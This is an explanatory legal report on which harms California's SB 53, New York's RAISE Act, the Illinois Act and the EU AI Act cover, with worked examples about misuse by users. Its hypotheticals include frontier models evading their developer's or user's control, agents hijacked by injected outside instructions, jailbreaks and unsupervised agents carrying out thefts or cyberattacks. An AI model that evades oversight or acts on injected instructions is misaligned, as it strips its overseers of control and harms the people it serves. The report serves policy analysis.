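# Which harms frontier AI transparency laws cover, including misuse by users

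## What frontier AI transparency laws are and whom they bind

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish their plans for preventing severe harm, to describe each new model when they release it, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025. The European Union's AI Act, a much broader statute, places similar duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

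Many of the harms at issue begin with a user who asks a model for help with a pathogen, uses it to run a fraud, or has it make a fake nude image of a classmate from a photograph. Other laws may punish the user. Transparency laws apply to the company that trained the model, and may require it to plan for this kind of misuse, tell the public about the risk, or report the event once it happens. Whether they do depends on how each law defines the harm it covers. The states use the term "catastrophic risk", which roughly means mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage from a short list of causes. The EU uses a wider term, "systemic risk". A misuse outside the definition triggers few of the developer's duties, even if it seriously harms the victim.

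### The developer writes the plan

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves most of the safety standard to the company, whereas in most safety regulation an agency sets the standard. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety plan must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, the mitigations that follow, and the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). The developer decides what the plan says on each subject. No provision sets a test score above which a company must hold a model back, or names a safeguard that every model must have.

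The plan still has legal force because the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. A large developer therefore breaks the law if it doesn't follow its published plan. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, presents this design as a response to a shortage of evidence. Legislators risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Mandatory disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design the safety practices, and the government checks their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (John Bailey, American Enterprise Institute,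 2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

A drawback of this design is that a cautious developer that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than one that promises little, because it has more commitments to breach. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California's current law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

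The statutes call the safety plan a frontier AI framework, and only large developers have to publish one. The other main duties in the three states are these:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments.
- Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state.
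- Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, by default every three months.
- In New York and Illinois, large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of supervision.
- In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

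The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Illinois Act's publication and framework duties and assesses the developer's internal controls. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require the audit report to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

In the EU, *Article 53* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that integrate the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models carry systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show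 that they comply.

### How the laws came about

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have made developers submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have had to be able to shut down their models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists other provisions that the later law left out: safety measures before training began, yearly audits, and penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

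Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

Newsom then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill but set out principles that became known as "trust but verify". Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around those principles. The bill had previously dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener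 Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he described the new provisions as writing into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised voluntarily.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after the veto. The new law still defines the models it covers by the amount of computing used to develop them, an approach he had criticized. The legislature partly conceded his point in its findings, acknowledging that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the thresholds every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

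New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment of March 27, 2026 replaced most of the original with California's definitions and duties. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lawmakers dropped the yearly audit, a ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models and the Act's own whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

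Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act uses the same template but restores the audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require an audit. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies compares nine frameworks and concludes that the most demanding proposals failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law.

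The requirements may expand. Moses reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on measures including mandatory independent verification and kill switches. The White House, however, wants Congress to override state AI laws, which remain in force until Congress or a court acts.

The EU enacted its AI Act earlier, in 2024, and the act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

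### Who is covered and who is not

All three states define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can exceed the threshold after its first training run. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

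Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each of the three laws applies only to large frontier developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller developer that ignores these duties.

The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, and it has no revenue test. *Article 51* (European Commission edition) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider above the threshold may contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission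 publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The state laws do not cover most businesses that work with AI. Davis Wright Tremaine states that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, licenses or hosts another company's model, or builds an application on top of it. It is less clear whether the laws cover a company that retrains someone else's model. The statutes count the original training run together with any changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but they do not specify whether a second company must count the computing power the first one used. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify frontier models to check whether they are covered. SB 1047 would also have covered providers of computing power and auditors.

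Because the state laws bind only frontier developers, they leave a gap in covering misuse, whatever the type of harm. If a user does damage through an app that runs on a frontier model, the model's developer has duties under these laws but the app's owner does not. If the app runs on a small open model, there may be no frontier developer behind it. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities, and its law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

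| Law | Dates | Threshold for the main duties | Supervising body | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 29, 2025; in force January 1, 2026 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general brings suits | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025; amended March 27, 2026; effective January 1, 2027 | Same as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general brings suits | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
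| Illinois Act | Signed July 6, 2026; effective January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Same as California | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general brings suits | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Presumption above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

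As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force. Penalties differ far more between Europe and the United States than among the three states. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, caps the fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover at €300 million. A first violation in any of the three states costs the same company at most $1 million.

### Disclosure, prohibition and liability

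People often describe these laws as making AI companies "responsible" for harm, which runs together three different legal tools.

A company breaches a duty to disclose by keeping silent or misleading the public, and under these laws also by departing from its own framework. Harm caused with a model is not itself a breach. If a large developer publishes a complete framework, follows it and reports on time, it has not violated SB 53, even if a user causes a catastrophe with its model.

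A prohibition makes conduct unlawful regardless of what the company has disclosed. Under the original RAISE Act, a large developer could not release a frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A regulator could therefore have challenged a model's release even if the company had fully disclosed the danger. The 2026 amendment removed this prohibition. The EU AI Act goes beyond disclosure by banning certain AI practices and letting the Commission require a provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk.

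Liability determines who pays for harm after it has happened, usually through a claim by the injured person. The terms are easy to confuse. The Future of Privacy Forum listed New York's deployment ban under "strict liability", which ordinarily means liability without fault, although the ban applied only where the risk was unreasonable. The state laws in their present form give victims no such claim. The New York text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the Illinois Act both rule out reading the statute as creating a private right of action, and in California only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. (Employees who suffer retaliation for whistleblowing can sue under SB 53, but that is a separate matter from harm to the public.)

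All three laws leave other legal duties in place. If a user defrauds or humiliates someone with the help of a model, the victim can still rely on any criminal, consumer-protection or injury law that applies, against the user and perhaps against the developer. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, most obviously the user in a case of misuse.

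## How the state laws define catastrophic risk

Most of a developer's duties under the three state laws depend on the meaning of "catastrophic risk". California wrote the definition, and New York and Illinois copied it.

The definition is one long sentence in SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces. A danger has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is a foreseeable and material risk.
- The developer's own development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
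- The harm would be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident the model would do at least one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

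Some dangers that meet these conditions still don't count, because the statute also has three exclusions.

### Size and conduct are both necessary

Several published summaries structure the definition differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists four items joined by "or": at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, expert-level help with weapons, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and evasion of control. *SB 53*, from the Wharton business school's Accountable AI Lab, lists the same four. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* treats New York's original bill similarly. If these items were alternatives, a model that briefly evaded its user's control and harmed nobody would pose a catastrophic risk.

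Under the statutory text, a danger counts as a catastrophic risk only if it involves both a large enough harm and at least one of three listed kinds of conduct. The casualty and damage thresholds are in the main clause, before the list, and the words "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing" connect them to it. "Any of the following" applies only to the three kinds of conduct.

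The bill's history also supports this. In July 2025, the draft still had two definitions, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month. One defined catastrophic risk as mass harm "involving a dangerous capability", and the other listed the dangerous capabilities. The committee's analysis for the September 11 hearing, also titled *SB 53*, reports that amendments merged the list into the definition of catastrophic risk, which still required mass harm.

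A lawyer could still argue that the phrase about a single incident qualifies only the property damage, because it comes directly after the word "property". Any foreseeable risk of 51 deaths would then count, whatever the model did. But the list includes murder, assault and nuclear weapons, and it would be odd for a legislature to name these and then apply them only to financial loss. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a chart also from the Future of Privacy Forum, correctly presents the requirements as cumulative.

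Whether the four items are read as alternatives changes what developers have to plan for. The statute does not cover the risk that an unsupervised agent could steal $500 from a user's bank account, because the loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. Nor does it cover the risk that a model's wrong advice about medicine doses could kill 200 people, because bad advice is not a listed kind of conduct. If the items were alternatives, both would be catastrophic risks.

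### Foreseeable risk and material contribution

The definition covers risks, so a developer has to deal with them before any harm occurs. The statutes do not define "foreseeable" or "material" or attach a probability to either. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to affect decisions. California's legislature named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in its findings, which made it easier to show that those dangers are foreseeable.

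It is harder to tell how unlikely an event can be and still be a material risk. A one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths might or might not count. The large developer is the first to decide, when it sets the capability thresholds in its framework.

The laws require only a fairly loose link between the developer and the harm. "Deployment" means letting third parties use, modify or copy the model or combine it with other software, which includes offering it to the public. "Use" includes the company's internal use of the model, and "storage" could matter if thieves copied the weights from a badly protected server. The developer's activity must contribute materially to the harm, but it need not be the main cause.

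### The size of the harm

The casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet it. Summaries often state this imprecisely. Wharton and the Future of Privacy Forum give the figure as 50 or more, and the synopsis of the September committee analysis gives it as "more than 50 deaths", which leaves out the injured. The statutes do not define "serious injury". A broken spine would surely count, but a court would have to decide whether severe psychological harm does.

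The damage threshold covers tangible and intangible property. California's July draft referred to "rights in money or property", but the final text dropped the mention of money. Bank balances and cryptocurrency presumably still count as intangible property, but medical bills and lost wages are harder to classify as property.

California and New York also exclude falls in the value of equity, in a separate section. This matters for attacks on listed companies, whose market value can fall by much more than the value of the physical or digital damage. If a cyberattack destroyed $700 million of equipment and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $700 million would count, which is below the threshold.

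The thresholds for casualties and damage apply separately, so an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $950 million of property would meet neither.

### One incident

The definition covers only harm from "a single incident", a term the statutes leave undefined. If a model helped ten unconnected attackers kill ten people each, it would have contributed to 100 deaths, but none of the incidents would reach the threshold. Harm that builds up through many small events is therefore outside the definition, however large the total.

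California's July draft was broader. It covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have let a prosecutor add up the losses from a long-running fraud. The legislature removed "scheme, or course of conduct" before passing the bill, and courts often treat such a deletion as deliberate. An attorney general who wanted a broader reading could still argue that a tightly coordinated campaign is one incident, since SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to serve its purposes. The argument is weaker the longer the campaign lasts and the more separate its victims are.

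### The listed kinds of conduct

The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, even if a human does everything else. This is the clearest case in which it covers a user's misuse of a chatbot. If a model gave expert help with a conventional bomb that killed 60 people, the harm would be large enough to qualify, but the conduct would not be on the definition's list.

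**Cyberattacks and other crimes** count only if the model itself engages in the conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The July draft was broader. It covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have included helping a human hacker, and it covered other crimes committed with "limited human intervention". The final wording excludes much ordinary criminal use, in which a person directs the model step by step.

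The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense, which means getting someone to hand over property by lying. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists "fraud", which is not in the statute. A deception can qualify as theft if it obtains money, but not if it only damages a reputation. The list omits sexual offenses, harassment, kidnapping and arson. California's July draft would have covered some of these through a general category of serious or violent felonies.

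A model cannot be guilty of a crime, so the statutes classify its conduct by the crime it would be if a human had committed it. Murder and theft normally depend on the offender's state of mind, and the statutes do not specify how to apply that requirement to a model.

Harm from a model evading its user's control can fall under the definition if it passes the casualty or damage threshold. This applies even if no crime occurs and the developer could still shut the model down.

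### The three exclusions

California's legislature added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity losses after July. The September committee analysis presents these changes as a response to opponents' concerns.

The exclusion for public information covers a model's output if the same information is available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can cite a textbook, for example, but not a competitor's chatbot. Without that limit, each company could defend its model by showing that other companies' models give the same information.

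Some cases could depend on how similar the form has to be. The September analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and also got detailed protocols. Lists of dangerous pathogens are easy to find elsewhere, so that part of the output would probably fall under the exclusion. A protocol that combines scattered methods so that a beginner can follow them may have no public equivalent, even if every fact in it is public. The exclusion also applies only to information, so it would not cover an agent carrying out a cyberattack, even with a well-known technique.

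The exclusion for the federal government covers its lawful activity, such as a military operation that uses a frontier model. It does not cover unlawful federal conduct or the acts of state or foreign governments. Separately, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

Harm caused by a model "in combination with other software" does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it. For example, if a hospital's computer system uses a frontier model to write appointment letters, and a fault in its separate drug-dispensing software kills 60 patients, the deaths do not count because the model had nothing to do with them. This exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. It also does not protect a developer whose model acts through other programs, as AI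 agents usually do, if the model's decisions cause the harm.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's text of the 2026 amendment and the Illinois General Assembly's text of its act define catastrophic risk with the same clauses as California's law: the foreseeable and material risk, the developer's contribution, both thresholds, the single incident, the three kinds of conduct and the three exclusions. All three list the same crimes, including "theft by false pretense", and their wording differs only in numerals and conjunctions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also treats the New York and California definitions as the same.

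The surrounding text differs a little more:

- California's findings name "malicious uses" as a source of catastrophic risk. New York's matching finding mentions catastrophic risks without saying where they come from, so a court has less guidance there on whether the legislature had misuse in mind.
- In all three states, giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model is not deployment. Illinois adds access for research.
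- SB 53 repeats the definition in its whistleblower provisions with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". An employee who handles safety risks at a frontier developer can therefore raise a catastrophic risk from one of its smaller models.

Identical wording in the state laws may also have slightly different effects, because each state has its own criminal law. Assault in New York generally requires an actual injury, while California's penal code defines it as an attempt to inflict one. This difference will rarely change the result when the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

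### The original RAISE Act's "critical harm"

New York started from a different definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it that June, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, that a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had "caused or materially enabled". As in California, the harm had to come about in one of the listed ways, but New York's list was different.

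| Element | SB 53, July 2025 draft | Original RAISE Act | Present text in all three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Grouping of the harm | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | No restriction | Single incident |
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level help with creation or release | Creation or use of a weapon | Expert-level help with creation or release |
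| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting one | Only if the conduct fits the general crime clause | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Any penal-law crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with no meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
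| Evading control | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's. Morrison Foerster describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, but the new definition widened what they cover in some respects and narrowed it in others.

New York's amendment lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 51, added evasion of control to the listed kinds of conduct, and dropped a special rule about harm that another person inflicts. But it also introduced the single-incident requirement and the three exclusions, and it cut a broad class of crimes down to four. Suppose an unsupervised AI system ran a chemical plant so recklessly that 150 people died. Reckless killing is a crime under New York's penal law, so the original act could have covered the case. Under the present list, the same conduct qualifies only if it amounts to murder or assault, or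 if the system had also evaded control.

Gluck's chart describes California's definition as wider than New York's, which is true for casualties and loss of control but not for crimes. The chart also lists California's casualty threshold as higher, but it is lower, at 50 casualties compared with New York's 100. It gives New York's test as "limited human intervention", but the bill that passed used "no meaningful human intervention".

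### Four worked examples

In the first case, a man with little laboratory training gets expert-level help from a frontier model, makes a pathogen and releases it once, killing 60 people. In the second, an AI agent running without supervision breaks into a cryptocurrency exchange and takes $1.2 billion in one event. In the third, a fraud ring uses a model to write its messages and takes $1.2 billion from 40,000 victims over a year. In the fourth, users of an image generator built on a frontier model make a million sexualized images of real people. The table shows whether the risk of each event counts as catastrophic under the current laws.

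| Element | Pathogen, 60 dead | Autonomous theft of $1.2 billion | Fraud ring, $1.2 billion | A million sexualized images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Pass | Pass | Pass for the total loss | Doubtful: the misuse is foreseeable, but harm of the required kind is less so |
| Material contribution | Pass, if the help made a real difference | Pass | Pass, if the model made the fraud much easier | Pass: the model makes the images |
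| Size of harm | Pass: 60 is more than 50 | Pass | Pass, if all losses count together | Doubtful: no deaths or large property loss, and "serious injury" is undefined |
| Single incident | Pass: one release | Pass | Fail: many thefts over a year | Fail: separate requests from many users |
| Listed conduct | Pass: weapons help | Pass: theft without oversight | Fail: people direct the fraud | Fail: none of the three kinds |
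| Exclusions | None, unless the help was public in similar form | None | None | None |
| **Catastrophic risk?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |
| Critical harm under the original RAISE Act? | No, unless at least 40 more people suffer serious injury | Yes | Probably not | No |

The pathogen case in the table might not qualify if its details were different. If the attacker released the pathogen in two cities a month apart and killed 30 people each time, the total would still be 60, but the releases would probably count as two incidents, and neither would reach the threshold. The exclusion for public information could also rule out the case if the model had only repeated a published protocol.

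The theft would not qualify if a hacker had chosen the target and approved each step, even if the loss were the same, because the agent must act independently. An agent that stole $900 million and reduced the exchange's market value by $500 million would not meet the damage threshold either, because lost equity does not count.

The fraud ring takes an average of $30,000 from each victim. It falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk because people run it and because its thefts are spread over a year. Handing the whole operation to an unsupervised agent would change only the first of these. If the agent emptied the same 40,000 accounts in one afternoon through a single flaw in a bank's software, the loss would probably count as one incident, and the risk would be catastrophic. California's July draft would have let the year's losses count together as a scheme or course of conduct, so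 the outcome would have depended on whether the ring's own role was small enough to be "limited human intervention". The original RAISE Act also had no single-incident rule. Its crime clause covered aiding and abetting, which might have fitted a model that helps fraudsters, but only if the model acted with no meaningful human intervention.

The number of images makes no difference, because the thresholds are based on deaths, serious injuries and dollars of property. Even if a court accepted that severe psychological harm is a serious injury, that 10,000 of the people in the images had suffered it, and that the whole episode was one incident, the risk would not be catastrophic. Making a sexualized image does not involve a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack, one of the four crimes or an escape from control. The definition could cover related extortion if an unsupervised agent used such images to threaten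 people for money and, in a single incident, extracted more than $1 billion or caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

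## When harm done by users counts under the state laws

None of the three state laws has a general category for misuse by users. The word "misuse" does not appear in SB 53, and "malicious uses" appears only in the legislature's findings, which impose no duties. A user's harmful act counts only if the model's part in it is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk and the harm is large enough.

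Earlier versions of the California and New York laws did name misuse. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made large developers describe how they tested for risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of the developer or user, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's original act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required protections against misuse. It also required tests of whether someone could misuse the model, modify it or combine it with other software in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

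The present laws instead require a large developer to describe how it identifies "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", regardless of who might exploit them. The committee's September 2025 analysis still describes the framework as explaining whether risks "arise from misuse or model evasion", although that wording is not in the bill. The committee evidently expected developers to deal with misuse, but its analysis does not specify which kinds.

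### Help with weapons

The CBRN clause plainly covers misuse because it has no condition about human supervision. It applies even if the user lied about the purpose, broke the terms of service or bypassed the model's safeguards. The committee's September analysis explains the clause by contrasting a search engine, which might point such a user to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can guide the user through making one.

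The help does have to be "expert-level". In Gluck's chart, this is a lower bar than the test in New York's original RAISE Act, which required the developer's activity to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. But it is higher in one respect, because the original act set no level of expertise for the help. If a crude poison gas killed 120 people, and the model's help was decisive but no better than a chemistry student could have given, the original act could have covered the case, while the present clause probably would not.

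### Cyberattacks and crimes that people direct

On its face, the clause on cyberattacks and crimes does not cover an attack that a person directs with a model's help. The condition "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" comes before "either a cyberattack or", so it applies to cyberattacks as well as the listed crimes.

The drafting history supports this reading. The vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) covered a model "providing precise instructions for" a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53's July draft also covered assistance. The final text keeps assistance in the weapons clause but drops it from the cyberattack clause, and a court would probably treat the difference as deliberate. The crime clause also changed from "limited" to "no meaningful" human involvement, which suggests that even a small but meaningful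 human role takes an attack outside the definition.

Published summaries agree, but each describes the clause in only one line and none examines a borderline case. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as covering cyberattacks or serious crimes without "meaningful human oversight". Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to assess whether their models could contribute to "autonomous criminal activity". The same phrase appears in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger legislation.

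A broader reading has serious support. SB 53's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks, which sounds like hacking by people with AI's help. Courts must also construe the act liberally. But findings cannot restore words that the legislature removed from the definition. They also fit the narrower reading, since a malicious person can launch an attack and leave the model to carry it out.

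A better argument is that "oversight", "intervention" and "supervision" all describe what a person does while the model is working, rather than giving the order. Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act listed, among their safety incidents, a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The present clause contains no similar wording. It therefore probably covers misuse by a criminal who gives an agent a target and then leaves it unsupervised.

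It is harder to argue that only protective oversight counts, and that a criminal steering the model is therefore not overseeing it. The clause refers to "human" oversight without specifying whose. Where the legislature cared who was in charge, as in the clause on evading control, it named the developer and the user.

Applied to a hacker, the clause gives these results:

- **The hacker asks for malicious code and runs it himself.** This is outside the clause, because the model does not carry out the attack.
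- **The hacker approves each step an agent takes.** This is also outside.
- **The hacker picks the target, checks in twice over two days and approves the final theft.** The result is uncertain. A court could look at the operation as a whole or at the long stretches between check-ins, and the statute does not say which.
- **The hacker runs 500 agents from a dashboard he hardly reads.** The clause probably covers this, since the supervision exists in name only.
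- **The hacker sets a goal and leaves.** The clause covers this if nobody else is supervising.

The distinction matters less when a developer assesses a model before release, because the developer cannot know how closely a future attacker will supervise the model. If the model could carry out an attack causing a billion dollars in damage without supervision, the developer must treat that as a potential catastrophic risk, even if most attackers would supervise it. A model that can only speed up skilled hackers, and could not complete an attack alone, poses no catastrophic risk under this clause, however many hackers use it.

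New York's original act could more easily be read to cover assistance. IAPP summarized it as applying to models that "could help a person commit a foreseeable crime", and the act's crime clause gave this reading some support by including "aiding and abetting". Aiding a crime means helping another offender, so if that offender's involvement always counted as human intervention, the reference to aiding and abetting would have covered little. However, the act's sponsors described its target as "automated criminal activity" in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. The 2026 amendment removed the reference to aiding and abetting on which the argument for covering assistance relied.

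### Models that evade control

The clause on evading control requires the model itself to do the evading. A model that helps its user commit a crime is doing what the user wants, so it has not evaded the user's control. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, also fits the clause badly, because it is the user who gets around the developer's controls.

A hijacked agent is a harder case. Suppose an outsider feeds instructions to a company's AI agent and turns it against the company. The company is the model's user and has lost control of it. But the ordinary meaning of "evading" suggests that the model itself gets away, and a model that is following an outsider's instructions arguably hasn't.

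### Linking the developer to another person's crime

The state laws require only that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm, and they have no special rule for harm that another person inflicts. In ordinary injury law, someone who made a stranger's deliberate crime possible may not be liable for it. That rule would make little sense in the weapons clause, because a person usually has to build or release the weapon.

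The original RAISE Act did have a special rule. Harm by an "intervening human actor" counted only if all of these were true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

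Under the act's wording, harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented did not count against the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer reverses this condition, stating that the harm must be one that could *not* have been "reasonably prevented", and the comparison column of Gluck's chart repeats the mistake. The reversed version would have excused developers whenever a reasonable precaution was available.

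The "probable consequence" requirement could have excluded most misuse. Releasing a capable model may make it foreseeable that someone will try to use it for a mass poisoning, but it rarely makes such an attack probable. A court might have read "probable" more loosely to avoid defeating the act's purpose, but the text gave developers a strong defense.

The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* removed all of these tests by repealing the whole original article and substituting California's wording, "materially contribute". A large developer can still argue that another person was responsible for a harm, but this does not change the definition of catastrophic risk. It is also little help to a company that failed to publish or follow its framework, because those violations do not depend on who caused any harm.

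The present test is looser, but its consequences for developers are milder. In the original act, the tests for intervening actors limited the scope of a ban on releasing dangerous models, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The present definition mainly determines which risks a developer has to assess and disclose, and which harms it has to report.

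### The chain from developer to user

Deployment includes letting others use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Harm can therefore count even if it happens several steps away from the developer, and almost no one else involved has a duty under these laws.

| Who causes the harm | That person's duty under the state laws | Does the definition extend to the harm? |
|---|---|---|
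| End user | None | Yes, through "use" |
| Business customer that builds an app on the model | None, unless it also trains frontier models | Yes, through "combination with other software" |
| Company that fine-tunes the model | Unclear | Yes, through "modification", if the result is still a frontier model |
| User of openly released weights | None, unless further training makes that user a frontier developer | Yes, through "copying" and "modification" |
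| Thief who steals the weights | None | Yes, through the developer's "storage" |

Harm done by users must still meet the rest of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A framework that considered the developer's own chatbot but not its business customers would leave out part of that risk. But the laws do not specify which links between the model and the harm a developer must examine, or how thoroughly. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that SB 53 does not stop a company from writing, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks.

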